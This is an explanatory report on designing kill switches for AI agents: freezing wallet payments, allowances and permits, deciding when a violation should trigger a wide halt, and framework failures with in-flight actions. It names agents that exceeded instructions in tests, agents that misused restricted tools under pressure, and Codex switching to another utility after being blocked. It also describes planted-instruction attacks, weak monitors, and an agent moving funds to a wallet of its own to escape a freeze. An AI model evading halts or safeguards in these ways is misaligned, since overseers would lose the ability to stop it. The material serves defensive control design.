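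The company has little time to stop a payment, because a new block arrives about every 12 seconds, according to AgentRoot's *The Four-Tier Kill Switch*. Under the design Ethereum adopted in 2022, finality normally comes after two periods of 32 block slots each, or about 13 minutes, but the company can't remove a payment during that wait once validators have accepted the block containing it. Other networks have different timings.

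A signed transfer that nobody has broadcast is easy to overlook. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary transfer has no expiry date and stays valid until its number is used. If the maintenance agent kept a copy of a signed transfer, the agent or anyone else who obtained the copy could send it weeks after the halt. The company should therefore use up that number even when no payment appears to be pending.

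### Four places to freeze

The company can block payments at the signing service, in the account itself, at a key with limited rights, or through the token's issuer. All four controls are in use today.

| Freeze | Speed | What the company has to trust | How the freeze ends | What can still leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signing service refuses | At once, when it learns of the halt | The service, and that no other copy of the key exists | The company's own reset | Transfers already signed, and old allowances |
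| Someone pauses a smart-contract account | When the pause enters a block | The account's code, and whoever can pause and unpause it | Another transaction from an authorised key | Old allowances |
| Someone revokes a limited key | When the revocation enters a block | The account's code for permissions | The company authorises a new key | Payments by other keys, and old allowances |
| The issuer freezes the wallet's tokens | When the issuer agrees and its transaction enters a block | The issuer's judgement and willingness to act | The issuer lifts it | Ether and other issuers' tokens |

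An allowance is a standing permission for somebody else to take tokens from the wallet. Only the issuer's freeze blocks one directly.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that freezes agents at the signing service. A separate process, the Worker, holds the keys and checks every request against the owner's policy, which can include a maximum amount, a list of permitted recipients and a budget. The Worker reads the payment details from the payment it is about to sign rather than from the agent's description. If a request breaks the policy, the Worker passes it to the owner for a decision.

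The owner freezes an agent with a signed command from their own device. The Worker then rejects all the agent's pending review requests, blocks new actions and stores the freeze so that it survives restarts. Lifting the freeze also requires the owner's signature. The freeze must be stored where the agent can't write. On a server, Wang accepts a file that belongs to a separate operating-system account. But the maintenance agent can install packages, so the web company should run the Worker on another machine.

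Wang warns that a freeze does not recall signed transactions that have left the Worker, money already in escrow, or allowances already granted. The owner has to revoke these on the blockchain. AESP also keeps counting a signed payment against the budget after it leaves the Worker, even if it never appears on the blockchain, because the agent could still broadcast it.

AESP is an open-source library with 208 tests. Wang wants it to block at least 90% of unauthorised requests automatically and add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical payment, but has not published results for either target. AESP's guarantees fail if the agent can call the signing functions directly or if an attacker controls the owner's phone. An attacker can also wait for the start of permitted payment hours and spend the remaining daily budget within seconds, probably before the owner can freeze anything.

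A smart-contract account is a program on the blockchain that holds money and carries out only the instructions its rules allow. It checks each payment when the payment executes, so a pause can stop a payment that the company has already signed and broadcast, if the pause enters a block first.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) uses this later check for a different purpose, to protect against changes an attacker may make on the blockchain between a transaction's approval and its inclusion. A guard either refuses the agent's proposed transactions or signs them together with conditions on their outcome, which the wallet contract checks at execution. The web company could add its halt epoch to such a contract, so that raising the epoch would invalidate every payment signed under an earlier one.

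The pause is also a transaction, so it costs a fee and takes at least until the next block. It may be publicly visible while it waits, and an attacker who sees it can offer a higher fee to get a payment through first. The signing service should therefore refuse new payments without waiting for the pause to take effect.

The company can keep the main key and give the agent a session key, which works only within set limits, such as a daily amount or an expiry date. The company can then revoke the session key and still use the account. But such limits can fail. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an audit by the security firm Quantstamp, which found that session keys with spending limits could drain an account because the code wrongly assumed that the account's state would stay the same across several calls. A second flaw made all session keys share the same permissions, so a key meant for small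 payments might have had the rights of a more powerful one.

Many companies that issue tokens keep the power to freeze them. The contract for USDC, a token that its issuer Circle redeems for US dollars, lets Circle block an address from sending or receiving it. The block also stops anyone with an allowance from taking USDC from that address. But the web company can't order a freeze, and the issuer may want a court order or a police request first. During the freeze, the web company can't move its own USDC out of the address either. Ether, Ethereum's built-in currency, has no issuer that could freeze it.

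### Permissions that outlive the halt

Pausing the wallet doesn't cancel an allowance, because the spender collects by calling the token's contract, not the wallet. That contract keeps its own record of who may take how much from whom. Standard token contracts authorise transfers based on ownership and approvals, not the wallet's policy (*Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement*, 2026).

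A permit is a signed message that creates an allowance when somebody submits it to the token contract. Suppose the maintenance agent owes a supplier 25 USDC by Friday, and the signing service signs a permit for that amount with Friday as its deadline. The deadline applies only to submitting the permit. If the supplier submits it on Thursday, the allowance has no expiry date. Anyone who steals the supplier's key a month later can send the 25 USDC to any address.

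You et al. studied this gap between what a person approves and what a signature allows. They generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 kinds, including transfers, permits and delegations, each with a buyer's instructions on who could receive how much and when. They then ran 62,979 short programs against the objects on local test blockchains, most of them using code from contracts in use. The programs submitted objects late, replayed them, or chose a different recipient. For 1,680 of the objects, at least one program moved money in a way the buyer's instructions ruled out.

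Ordinary checks missed many of these 1,680 cases. Even after checking the displayed details and expiry date, and confirming that every address was on an approved list, 265 cases still passed. Ninety of them were permits and similar permissions that named the right payee, amount and token. The rest included authorisations that became valid too early and pairs that authorised the same payment twice. Simulating the intended payment missed 840 of the 1,680, because a simulation follows only one of the actions a signature allows.

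In one test, a permit for 285.09 USDC had a deadline 30.8 hours after signing. A program submitted it immediately but took the money 31.9 days after signing, 30 days after the buyer's instructions had expired.

You et al. also built a checker, Closure, that works out what any holder of a signed object could do with it. Closure rejected all 1,680 bad objects and accepted the other 450. The same team wrote the checker and most of the attacks, which makes the perfect score less impressive. A separate tool that composed its own attacks found violations in 49 of 56 bad objects and in none that Closure had accepted. The team chose the kinds of mistakes to test, so the counts don't show how often real agents or shops make them.

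Their analysis implies that a signature for a payment with a deadline should fix the recipient, cap the total and limit when the transfer can execute. Ordinary allowances cap the total but don't restrict the recipient or the timing. USDC also supports ERC-3009, in which the signature fixes the recipient, the amount and the period during which the transfer can execute.

Even a signature that meets all three conditions can remain valid after the agent is halted. If the signing service authorises a payment on Monday that can execute until Friday, and the agent is halted on Tuesday, the payment is still valid for three more days. The company can reduce this risk by making signed payments expire sooner.

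The company also needs a list of every permission the service has signed. An allowance is recorded on the blockchain, but a permit isn't recorded there until somebody submits it. Setting an allowance to zero doesn't cancel an unsubmitted permit, because the holder can still submit it and create the allowance again. Each permit has its own number, separate from the account's transaction numbers. The company can cancel a permit by signing another with the same number and an amount of zero, then getting that one into a block first.

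### Three payments when the halt arrives

Suppose the maintenance agent's wallet holds 2,000 USDC when a halt reaches the signing service at 2 p.m. on Tuesday. Three payments are at different stages:

| Payment | State at 2 p.m. | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting bill, 400 USDC | The agent has asked for it, but the service hasn't signed | Refuse to sign |
| Software licence, 250 USDC | Signed as transaction 41 and broadcast | Try to get another transaction 41 into a block first |
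| Old monitoring contract, 300 USDC | The supplier holds an allowance from March | Revoke the allowance before the supplier uses it |

The hosting bill is simple. The service refuses, and the 400 USDC stays in the wallet.

The other two require new signatures, which a frozen signing service would normally refuse to produce. The company therefore needs a separate way for an administrator to get signatures from the service during a halt, only for cancelling payments and reducing permissions. The agent must have no access to it.

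The administrator can deal with both payments by signing one instruction, "set the monitoring supplier's allowance to zero", twice. The first copy is numbered 41 and offers a higher fee than the licence payment, and the second is numbered 42. If the first copy gets into a block before the licence payment, it revokes the allowance and cancels the licence payment, and the second copy changes nothing. If the licence payment gets in first, the company loses 250 USDC, but the second copy can still revoke the allowance.

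In either case, the monitoring supplier, or a thief with its key, may see the pending revocation and collect the 300 USDC before it takes effect. The company could lose up to 550 USDC, even though the signing service stopped immediately. Pausing a smart-contract account could have stopped the licence payment but not the use of the allowance.

The company should include these older commitments when it works out how much it could lose. The earlier limit, S + r × T, covers the agent's saved-up spending limit and what it can spend before the halt takes effect. The fuller limit is

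```
S + r × T + P + A
```

where P is the total of payments already signed but not yet executed, and A is the total that others can still take under allowances and permits. Here P is 250 and A is 300. The wallet's balance caps the loss, which matters if an allowance is unlimited. In that case it may be quicker to move all the tokens to a new wallet, where the old allowances don't apply, than to revoke them one by one.

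### Freezes that link the blockchain and the server

So far, a server problem has led to a wallet freeze. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain contract that responds to an agent's behaviour elsewhere. The contract is part of a design for an economy in which agents with different owners take on tasks, and contracts assign the work and release payment.

One part of the contract, the Guardian, freezes a task if the agent strays too far from its usual behaviour or makes more than 40 tool calls, or if the task generates more than 120 messages. The agent then can't submit proof that it has finished, so the contract doesn't pay it for that task. Only a human panel can unfreeze the task. By default, three freezes of one agent within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop, though an agent with a good reputation can have up to six.

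Tool calls and messages aren't visible on the blockchain, so the Guardian depends on monitoring software to report them. Ruan and Zhang also plan a local copy of the freeze to stop the task while the blockchain confirms the freeze, but they acknowledge that a malicious service running in the same environment could suppress that copy. The freeze covers only the task, so if the maintenance agent took a job in AgentCity and the Guardian froze that job, the agent could still delete files on the web company's server and pay suppliers from its wallet.

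AgentCity is still a proposal with a small prototype, in which five agents made the rules. Ruan and Zhang have specified experiments with up to 1,000 agents but report no results from them, and they have not yet published addresses for contracts on a live network.

AgentRoot's product works in the opposite direction, using a record on Ethereum to stop an agent's activity elsewhere. Each agent has an attestation, a signed public statement that identifies it. The agent reaches outside services through AgentRoot's proxy, which holds the access keys and checks the attestation on every request. To stop the agent, the owner revokes the attestation from their own wallet. Once the revocation is in a block, the proxy refuses all further requests.

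For the web company, this would be a halt record that survives restarts, restored backups and the loss of its own servers. The owner can write the revocation without AgentRoot, but AgentRoot's proxy still has to read and enforce it. AgentRoot therefore overstates the owner's independence when it claims the shutdown doesn't depend on a company or platform. The product page doesn't specify what the proxy does when it can't reach Ethereum or include independent test results.

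The revocation also can't be undone, so the agent would permanently lose its attestation after a false alarm. AgentRoot has a separate, reversible switch that takes effect at once, which makes more sense as a first response. Neither switch would stop shell commands on the company's server, and they would stop payments from the agent's wallet only if the signing service checked the same record. AgentRoot's security argument assumes that the agent has no wallet. The maintenance agent has one, so the company would have to revoke attestations with a different key that the agent can't use.

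### Agents that hold their own keys

The company's own freezes work only if it controls something the agent needs. Suppose the maintenance agent rents a machine elsewhere before the halt, creates a new wallet there and pays 2,000 USDC into it. The company can't freeze that money itself, because its signing service doesn't hold the new key and it has no right to pause the account. Alqithami calls blockchain keys bearer assets because whoever has the key controls the money.

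A smart-contract account doesn't help freeze transfers if the agent holds its only controlling key. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* argues that whoever holds that key can always send the assets outside the enforcement mechanism or open a new account under the same key. A pause works only if someone else also has authority over the account and the agent cannot revoke that authority.

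The remaining options depend on third parties. Circle could freeze the USDC, but the agent may have exchanged it for ether by then. The owner of the rented machine could switch it off, and the model's provider could cut off access. But the agent may have copies on other machines, or use a model that runs on its own hardware. If it runs in a confidential virtual machine, seizing the hardware might not reveal the wallet key.

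Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that combining AI agents with decentralised systems could create "unstoppable autonomous agents". Blockchains are designed to stay available to users even when some of the parties running them try to block someone, and this would protect such an agent too. They consider it an open research question which such threats are realistic and what would work against them.

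The web company has far more control before the money leaves. If its signing service pays only addresses that a person has approved, the agent can fund a wallet of its own only by getting the wallet's address approved or by finding an approved supplier willing to pass the money on.

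## Whether one violation should stop everything

The web company can now extend a halt from the server to the wallet, so it has to decide which violations should trigger one. The simplest policy is a wide halt, where a serious violation in any domain stops the agent in all of them.

### The argument, tested on three cases

The argument for this policy has three premises:

1. A serious violation is evidence about the agent, and not only about the tool it used.
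2. The same agent decides what to do in every domain.
3. A needless freeze costs less than continued misuse.

If these hold, a violation anywhere should stop the agent everywhere.

Suppose the maintenance agent means to delete `/srv/customers-old` but types `/srv/customers`, and the operating system refuses the command. This shows that the agent makes mistakes, which the company already knew. Now suppose a supplier's invoice contains a planted instruction to send the customer database to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. This is much stronger evidence against the agent, because it is following an attacker's text, and that text is still in the model's input. Or suppose a thief copies the agent's cloud token and uses it from another computer. This shows that the token is compromised, but the agent may have done nothing wrong.

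Tests by AISI give the first premise some support. Scientific American reports that two of the unsanctioned actions in those tests came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended. But AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and misconfigured some prompts. A violation can also result from the agent's circumstances. In a benchmark described in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Cheat When Operational Pressure Mounts, Research Shows*, models misused restricted tools 18.6% of the time under low pressure, and more than twice as often when time or steps ran short.

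The second premise clearly holds for the planted instruction. If the firewall blocks the database transfer, the agent may act on the same text through the wallet. After the mistyped path, the same agent still decides on payments, but an error in a folder name has no bearing on an invoice. The premise is false for the stolen token, because the thief decides what happens in the cloud account. Halting the agent would stop the thief only if it also disabled the token.

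The third premise depends on how often the alarm is wrong.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is compromised, meaning that an attacker controls what the agent does. A detector catches 95% of those sessions and raises false alarms in 1% of the rest. Over 100,000 sessions, that gives:

| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 100 | 95 |
| Not compromised | 99,900 | 999 |

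Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are genuine, so an alarm means compromise about 8.7% of the time. If p is that probability, H the harm a wide halt avoids in a compromised session and C the cost of a needless stop, the halt pays when

```
p × H > (1 − p) × C
H / C > (1 − p) / p = 999 / 95 ≈ 10.5
```

The third premise is therefore too weak. A needless freeze may well do less harm than continued misuse, but the company has more than ten needless freezes for every misuse it stops.

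H should include only harm that a narrower response would not have prevented. If the operating system has already refused a deletion, those files are safe, and H is the harm the agent would do next. If the worst it could do is empty a wallet of 2,000 USDC, a wide halt is worthwhile only if a needless stop costs less than about $190. Investigating one could easily take $190 worth of an administrator's time. At 100 sessions a day, there would be roughly one false alarm a day and one real compromise every ten days.

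Real detectors can do far worse. *SkillHarm* (2026) studied attacks through skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for particular tasks. Against one type of attack, a guardrail using GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% of successful attacks and blocked 42% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. With Sonnet 5, it missed 36% and blocked 26%. If 1 session in 1,000 were compromised, H would have to be more than 400 times C with either model. Some of the blocked runs may have contained failed attacks, so false alarms could be rarer in ordinary work.

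Running the same detector again may not help, so a second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the monitoring missed half the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times.

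The company gains most by reducing false alarms. In the example, catching every compromised session would lower the required ratio only from 10.5 to 10, but cutting false alarms to 0.1% would lower it to about 1.05. Even a rule that caught half the compromised sessions would justify a wide halt if it misfired only once in 100,000 normal ones, because its alarms would be right 98% of the time. A detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works when false alarms must be rare. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that models with similar overall scores for judging agents' actions performed differently at low false-alarm rates.

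A halt across all domains should depend on a narrow rule that rarely triggers by mistake, such as one against sending the customer database to an address the company has never used. A more sensitive detector can still block individual actions or alert a person.

### Outages, dependent services and disabled controls

An attacker who can't get money out of the wallet may settle for an outage. Under a wide halt, a planted instruction doesn't have to succeed, because even a refused attempt would stop the company's payments. There is little direct evidence on deliberately triggered halts, but in tests by Lee and colleagues, AutoGuard halted 16.4% of the runs that the model had not already refused, even when the operator had told the agent to ignore such text.

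An outage is better than a theft when the halt prevents the theft, but in this case the enforcement point has already refused the action. Attackers could also trigger the switch deliberately to cause an outage. The average effect looks minor, since one more such session per 1,000 raises the required ratio only from 10.5 to about 11.6. But attackers can choose the moment when a stop does the most harm, such as an hour before the hosting bill is due.

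The web company can make this attack less useful by stopping the session that read the invoice, setting the invoice aside and starting a new session without it. The attacker then needs a new document for each interruption. This isn't enough if the agent has already saved the instruction somewhere a later session will find it.

Other services may also depend on the agent. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that workflows could fail overnight if a model became unavailable. He was discussing a shutdown by the model's developer, but a wide halt has the same effect on anything that needs the agent. The usual reply is to plan a fallback, which for the maintenance agent could be a person who can install urgent patches and pay bills by hand. A fallback lowers C, but it doesn't help with work that nobody else can do in time.

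Operators may also disable or avoid a control that keeps interrupting useful work. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis of a week of alerts from customers' computers, gives an example of Claude Code listing saved Windows credentials while running with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Banning agents can be worse. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* warns that staff then adopt agents that nobody monitors and that generally have no off switch. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) adds that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

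Keeping the switch's settings away from the people who run the agent would prevent some of this, but it wouldn't stop them from using another agent outside the company's controls. It is better to reduce false alarms and choose a response that disrupts less work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that plan physical tasks and shows how hard it is to limit false alarms while still protecting against attacks. With the AgentSpec guardrail, agents completed 63.76% of safe tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guardrail. But AgentSpec also gave the weakest protection, and attacks still produced a hazard in 35.55% of cases.

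### Steering the agent back to its task

Check Point, a security company, argues that a kill switch should be a last resort. According to the Finnish technology site ETN, the company says that agents hijacked by an attacker need an immediate automatic stop, but it considers agents that pursue their own task too single-mindedly a much more common problem. For these it recommends steering, in which a control compares each planned action with the original task, blocks unsafe actions and offers a safe alternative.

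ETN reports that in Check Point's own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did without protection. ETN gives no figures and notes that the tests were done in a research setting and did not measure a commercial product. Check Point has an interest in the result because it sells runtime protection for agents. It also argues on its blog that if the only choices are to allow everything or block AI, "the business will route around security".

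Academic work partly supports the case for steering. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks how data moves through an agent's work and checks the movements against written policies. When an action breaks a policy, the agent receives feedback specific to that policy and situation. On the benchmark AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than with no defence. Steering can therefore work against attacks as well as over-eager agents, at least where a policy covers the harmful action.

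Stopping an agent after one violation may add little over refusing the single call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks tool calls against policies written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. None of the 1,702 calls that the guard blocked went through. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no guard, 70.9% when a refusal came with feedback and 68.9% when it didn't. With feedback, the change in task success ranged from +4.4 percentage points for one model to −6.5 for another.

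Steering also takes more work than blocking. *S³* (2026), a defence with a separate recovery step, needed more safety checks when it helped agents recover than when it only blocked them.

Security vendor Airlock Digital claims that blocking an agent without guiding it can make its behavior riskier, according to Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026). The company is unrelated to the Airlock design for confidential virtual machines. It sells guidance as well as blocking, so it has an interest in the claim, but one of the examples from Sophos fits part of it. OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer with a Windows utility that attackers often misuse. After security software blocked several attempts, Codex switched to another such utility. The installer came from Python's official site, so the agent was doing legitimate work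 in a suspicious way.

Steering is enough for the mistyped path. The operating system refuses the deletion and gives the reason, and the agent corrects the path. Steering does nothing about the stolen token, because the thief has no reason to take the advice. After the planted instruction, a refusal with an explanation may return the agent to its task, but the attacker's text is still in its input, so the company would be relying on its policies to cover whatever the agent tried next.

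### From one action to the whole account

There are several options between refusing one action and stopping everything. Axios reports that the Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. PointGuard AI's *Implement Agent Kill Switches* also describes an option to stop groups of agents.

JetStream Security argues for stopping only one agent. Its chief executive, Raj Rajamani, says companies hold back on AI partly because they can't stop one system without affecting others. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* describes the company's product, which records each agent's access rights in a "Blueprint" and links every action to the person who requested it, the agent that performed it and the agent's owner. The kill switch revokes only the targeted agent's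 rights, and an operator can restore them later.

A simple calculation supports JetStream's approach. Suppose a company has 50 agents and a needless stop costs $200 for each. If an alarm is right 8.7% of the time, stopping one agent is worthwhile when a correct stop prevents more than about $2,100 of harm. Stopping all 50 is worthwhile only when it prevents more than about $105,000. But these are JetStream's own claims, and they depend on an accurate map of access rights, including any shared tokens and copied keys.

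Stopping a single agent is also too narrow a response when the trouble has spread. Laurmaa (2026) writes in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* that one agent's change of position can lead the others to change theirs. Laurmaa works for Check Point, a security vendor, but agents also coordinated on message boards in the Hugging Face incident, and some agents in AISI's tests left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, advises companies to divide their agents into small local groups. These would be especially useful if agents were grouped by what they share, such as memory or credentials.

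The scope should cover everything the violation casts doubt on. For the web company, that suggests:

| Violation | What to stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A mistyped path, refused in time | The action | The agent can correct it |
| Repeated attempts to get around a refusal | The session | Feedback isn't working, but the agent may only be persistent |
| The agent acts on a planted instruction | The agent, in every domain | It may use another tool, or may have left files and jobs for later sessions |
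| The agent tries to change its halt record or an enforcement point | The agent, in every domain | The company could lose the ability to stop it later |
| Someone else uses the agent's credential | That credential, and any others the thief could have reached | The thief is acting, and may have taken more than one |
| Several agents follow the same planted text or coordinate a violation | The group | Stopping one leaves the others working |
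| An attacker controls the account that manages the agents | The account | The attacker could restart or replace any agent |

If the planted instruction reached a session that couldn't save anything, start other work or share memory, stopping the session would be enough. The maintenance agent has a shell, so the company can't assume its session is limited in this way.

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a simple way to move from the first row of the table to the second. Its guardrail rejects an unsafe action, gives a reason and lets the agent propose another. If none of a fixed number of attempts is approved, the run ends.

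Vendors disagree about whether a program or a person should trigger the wider stops. Okta, which manages logins and access rights, says that policy violations never trigger its kill switch for agents and that an administrator must do it by hand. Trust3 AI's switch can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold, according to TechRadar. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals, in which 11% said they automatically block agents that go beyond their job, 38% said they wait for a person's approval and 24% said they only log the event.

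When an alarm is uncertain, the web company could automatically hold payments and let the agent continue with reversible work until an administrator has reviewed the alarm. If delaying payments for an hour costs $10, the hold is worthwhile once it prevents about $105 of harm. The agent could spend that much in less than 11 seconds. The hold should end only when the administrator releases it.

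## Actions already under way when the stop arrives

A halt usually arrives while the agent is in the middle of an action. The maintenance agent may be downloading an invoice, waiting for the bookkeeper to approve a payment, or handing an email to the mail server. These are in-flight actions, which the agent began before the halt and which could still take effect after it.

### Commit points

A halt can prevent an action only before its commit point, the moment after which the agent's side can no longer withdraw it. After that, the company can only repair the damage.

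An email from the agent first enters a queue on the company's own mail server, where an administrator can still delete it. The email commits when the recipient's mail server accepts it. If the company uses an outside mail service and can't reach that service's queue, the email commits earlier, when the service accepts it.

The company should treat the signature as the commit point for a wallet payment, because once a signed transfer has been sent, the company can only try to stop it by getting a competing transaction into a block first.

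A file deletion commits when the operating system carries out the system call, usually within a fraction of a millisecond. Restoring the file from a backup is a repair, and it loses any changes made since the backup. The company can delay the commit point by having the agent's delete command only move files to a holding folder, which a separate program empties a week later. An administrator then has a week to step in.

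Some actions take effect in stages. A card payment may start with an authorisation, which reserves the money, and end with a capture, which takes it. A halt between the two leaves the payment half finished, with the money reserved but not taken.

Whether an action has committed isn't always visible from the agent's side. If the connection drops after the runtime has sent a payment request, the payment may or may not have gone through. One of the rules for runtime builders in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) is that every tool call a person saw start must later appear as finished, failed or not run. After a halt, a fourth label, "unknown", would be useful, because somebody who sees "failed" next to a payment may send it again.

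### Why a check can be out of date

An agent's permission to act can change between the moment an enforcement point checks it and the moment the action proceeds. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose the signing service reads the halt state, finds it clear and starts preparing a transfer. The halt arrives a tenth of a second later, and the service signs a tenth of a second after that. The agent has made a payment while halted, even though every component worked as designed.

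Checking later narrows the gap, and the company can close it completely where one component controls both the check and the commit point. The signing service could take a lock before it reads its copy of the halt state and hold the lock until it has signed. Only one operation can hold the lock at a time, and an incoming halt would need it too, so the service would either sign before the halt takes effect or find the halt and refuse. The service should confirm the halt only once the halt has the lock, so that the administrator's screen never shows "stopped" while the service is still signing.

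Approvals leave a much longer gap, since hours can pass between a person's decision and the action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu et al., 2026) tested this with simulated bank transfers in Agno, an agent framework. A person approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve. Before the agent resumed, another authorised payment went through, so the transfer no longer met the condition. The agent made the transfer anyway in all four trials with each of three models.

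In another test, the person sent new instructions that withdrew one approved transfer and approved a different one. The withdrawn transfer still went through in all four trials with each model, because the framework acted on the stored approval before it processed the new text. To cancel an approval, an administrator therefore has to revoke the approval itself, for example by raising the halt epoch, because new instructions to the agent may come too late.

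*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the whole call, including its parameters, while it waits for approval, so the call that runs is the one the person approved. But facts the call depends on, such as a bank balance, can still change during the wait. LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, advises developers to read prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause, before the agent changes anything.

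Models can also create a gap by checking something with one tool and acting on it with another. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes merging the two tools into one, so that the model doesn't reason between the check and the action. It also tests rewording the user's prompt and watching for risky pairs of calls. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the three measures together cut the share of runs with such a gap from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks. This modest improvement suggests it is better to put the check at the commit point than to rely on how the model plans.

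### Four guarantees

Most agent frameworks have commands for pausing a run, rejecting an action or cancelling the work. An operator would naturally expect the following from them:

1. While a run is paused for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect. (A gated action is one that the operator wants a person to approve first.)
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. After a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
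4. After the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing from that run takes effect.

None of the six frameworks tested in a July 2026 preprint met all four of these guarantees. The tests used small programs with scripted behavior, so a model's choices could not affect the outcome. The preprint's only author also built the remedy it proposes, SoundGate, a program that decides whether an agent's actions may go ahead.

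### An action that runs during an approval pause

A model can request several tool calls in one reply, and many frameworks run them at the same time. For example, the maintenance agent might need to restart the web server and email customers about the downtime. One branch of the workflow asks the administrator to approve the plan and then restarts the server, while a parallel branch sends the email. The framework pauses the first branch, but the second continues. If the administrator rejects the plan, customers have already been told about downtime that isn't going to happen.

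LangGraph runs parallel branches in rounds. The email goes out in the same round that raises the approval request, before the framework passes that request to anyone, so a quicker administrator could not stop it. In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the test program's scripted rejection.

SoundGate's developer tested which actions take effect during an approval pause by generating 1,000 random LangGraph workflows with one approval step each. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval step, in the same round, took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own path. An approval step therefore holds back the actions that come after it, and the company should put one directly before each risky action.

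Whether the leak counts as a defect is debatable. *Agent-First Tool API* deliberately lets an agent continue other tasks while one call awaits approval, so that a single risky operation doesn't hold up the whole session. SoundGate's developer agrees that parallel branches generally shouldn't wait for each other, and objects only that operators who add an approval step expect the risky action to wait, wherever it sits in the workflow.

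A rejection can also fail because the workflow ignores it. Deng and colleagues replayed public workflows written for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and compared what happened after "Approve" and "Reject". Of the 59 workflows they could compare, four carried out the action after a rejection. Three never checked the answer before sending a customer reply, queuing a video or publishing a post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the status as "Approved". All four would pass an inspection that only checks whether the workflow contains an approval step.

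### An action that runs twice, or not at all

When a LangGraph workflow resumes after a pause, it reruns the current node, or step, from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. If the maintenance agent's node pays a supplier and then pauses to ask the bookkeeper to confirm the accounting entry, it pays the supplier again when the bookkeeper answers.

LangChain documents this behavior and tells developers to put such actions after the pause or make them idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect. A payment is idempotent if the payment service ignores a second request with the same invoice number. Three of the other frameworks avoid the problem by keeping the results of completed work when they pause.

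A framework can also skip approved actions when it restores a paused workflow. Deng and colleagues paused and restored workflows in CrewAI, another agent framework, at points where parallel branches meet or the workflow chooses a route. The framework recorded every approval but never carried out 336 of the 672 approved actions, because it had lost track of which steps remained. After they fixed the tracking, all 672 were carried out. A missed payment to a supplier is usually a smaller problem than a double payment, but it could lead to one if somebody notices it and pays by hand, and the original payment later goes through.

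### An action that lands late

Whether a framework can interrupt a running tool depends partly on how the tool runs. In Python, a tool written as a coroutine hands control back to the framework while it waits, and the framework can cancel it then. A tool on a separate worker thread doesn't hand control back, so the framework can report the run as cancelled while the thread keeps running and eventually sends the payment. In JavaScript, even a tool written as an async function keeps running, because the language has no way to interrupt a promise (its standard form for work in progress). The same payment code can therefore be safe to cancel in one setting and unsafe in another, and the administrator's screen would not show which.

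Joshi's stopping rule forbids starting any new tool call or model request after a stop. The rule is necessary, but it doesn't cover a tool that is already running. Joshi's own runtime passed the test for this rule but failed the wider checklist item on stopping, which shows how hard stopping is to get right.

Timeouts fail in a similar way. If a framework waits 30 seconds for a payment tool and then reports a timeout, the tool may still send the payment at 35 seconds. By then, the agent may already have retried. CrewAI instead reports the timeout only after the tool has finished, so the caller waits past the deadline and the action happens anyway. OpenAI's Agents SDK sensibly rejects a timeout setting on any tool it can't interrupt.

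### Results for six frameworks

The table shows which failures SoundGate's developer could reproduce. The cancellation results are for tools that run on worker threads, except in LangGraph.js, which doesn't distinguish tools this way.

| Framework | Runs during an approval pause | Repeats on resume | Lands after cancellation | Lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
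| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | Lands after the deadline, but before the timeout report |

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no time limit for a whole run, so their timeout results come from a deadline the developer imposed from outside. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the first column covers four independent designs, not five. New releases may have changed some of these results.

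### How often this happens

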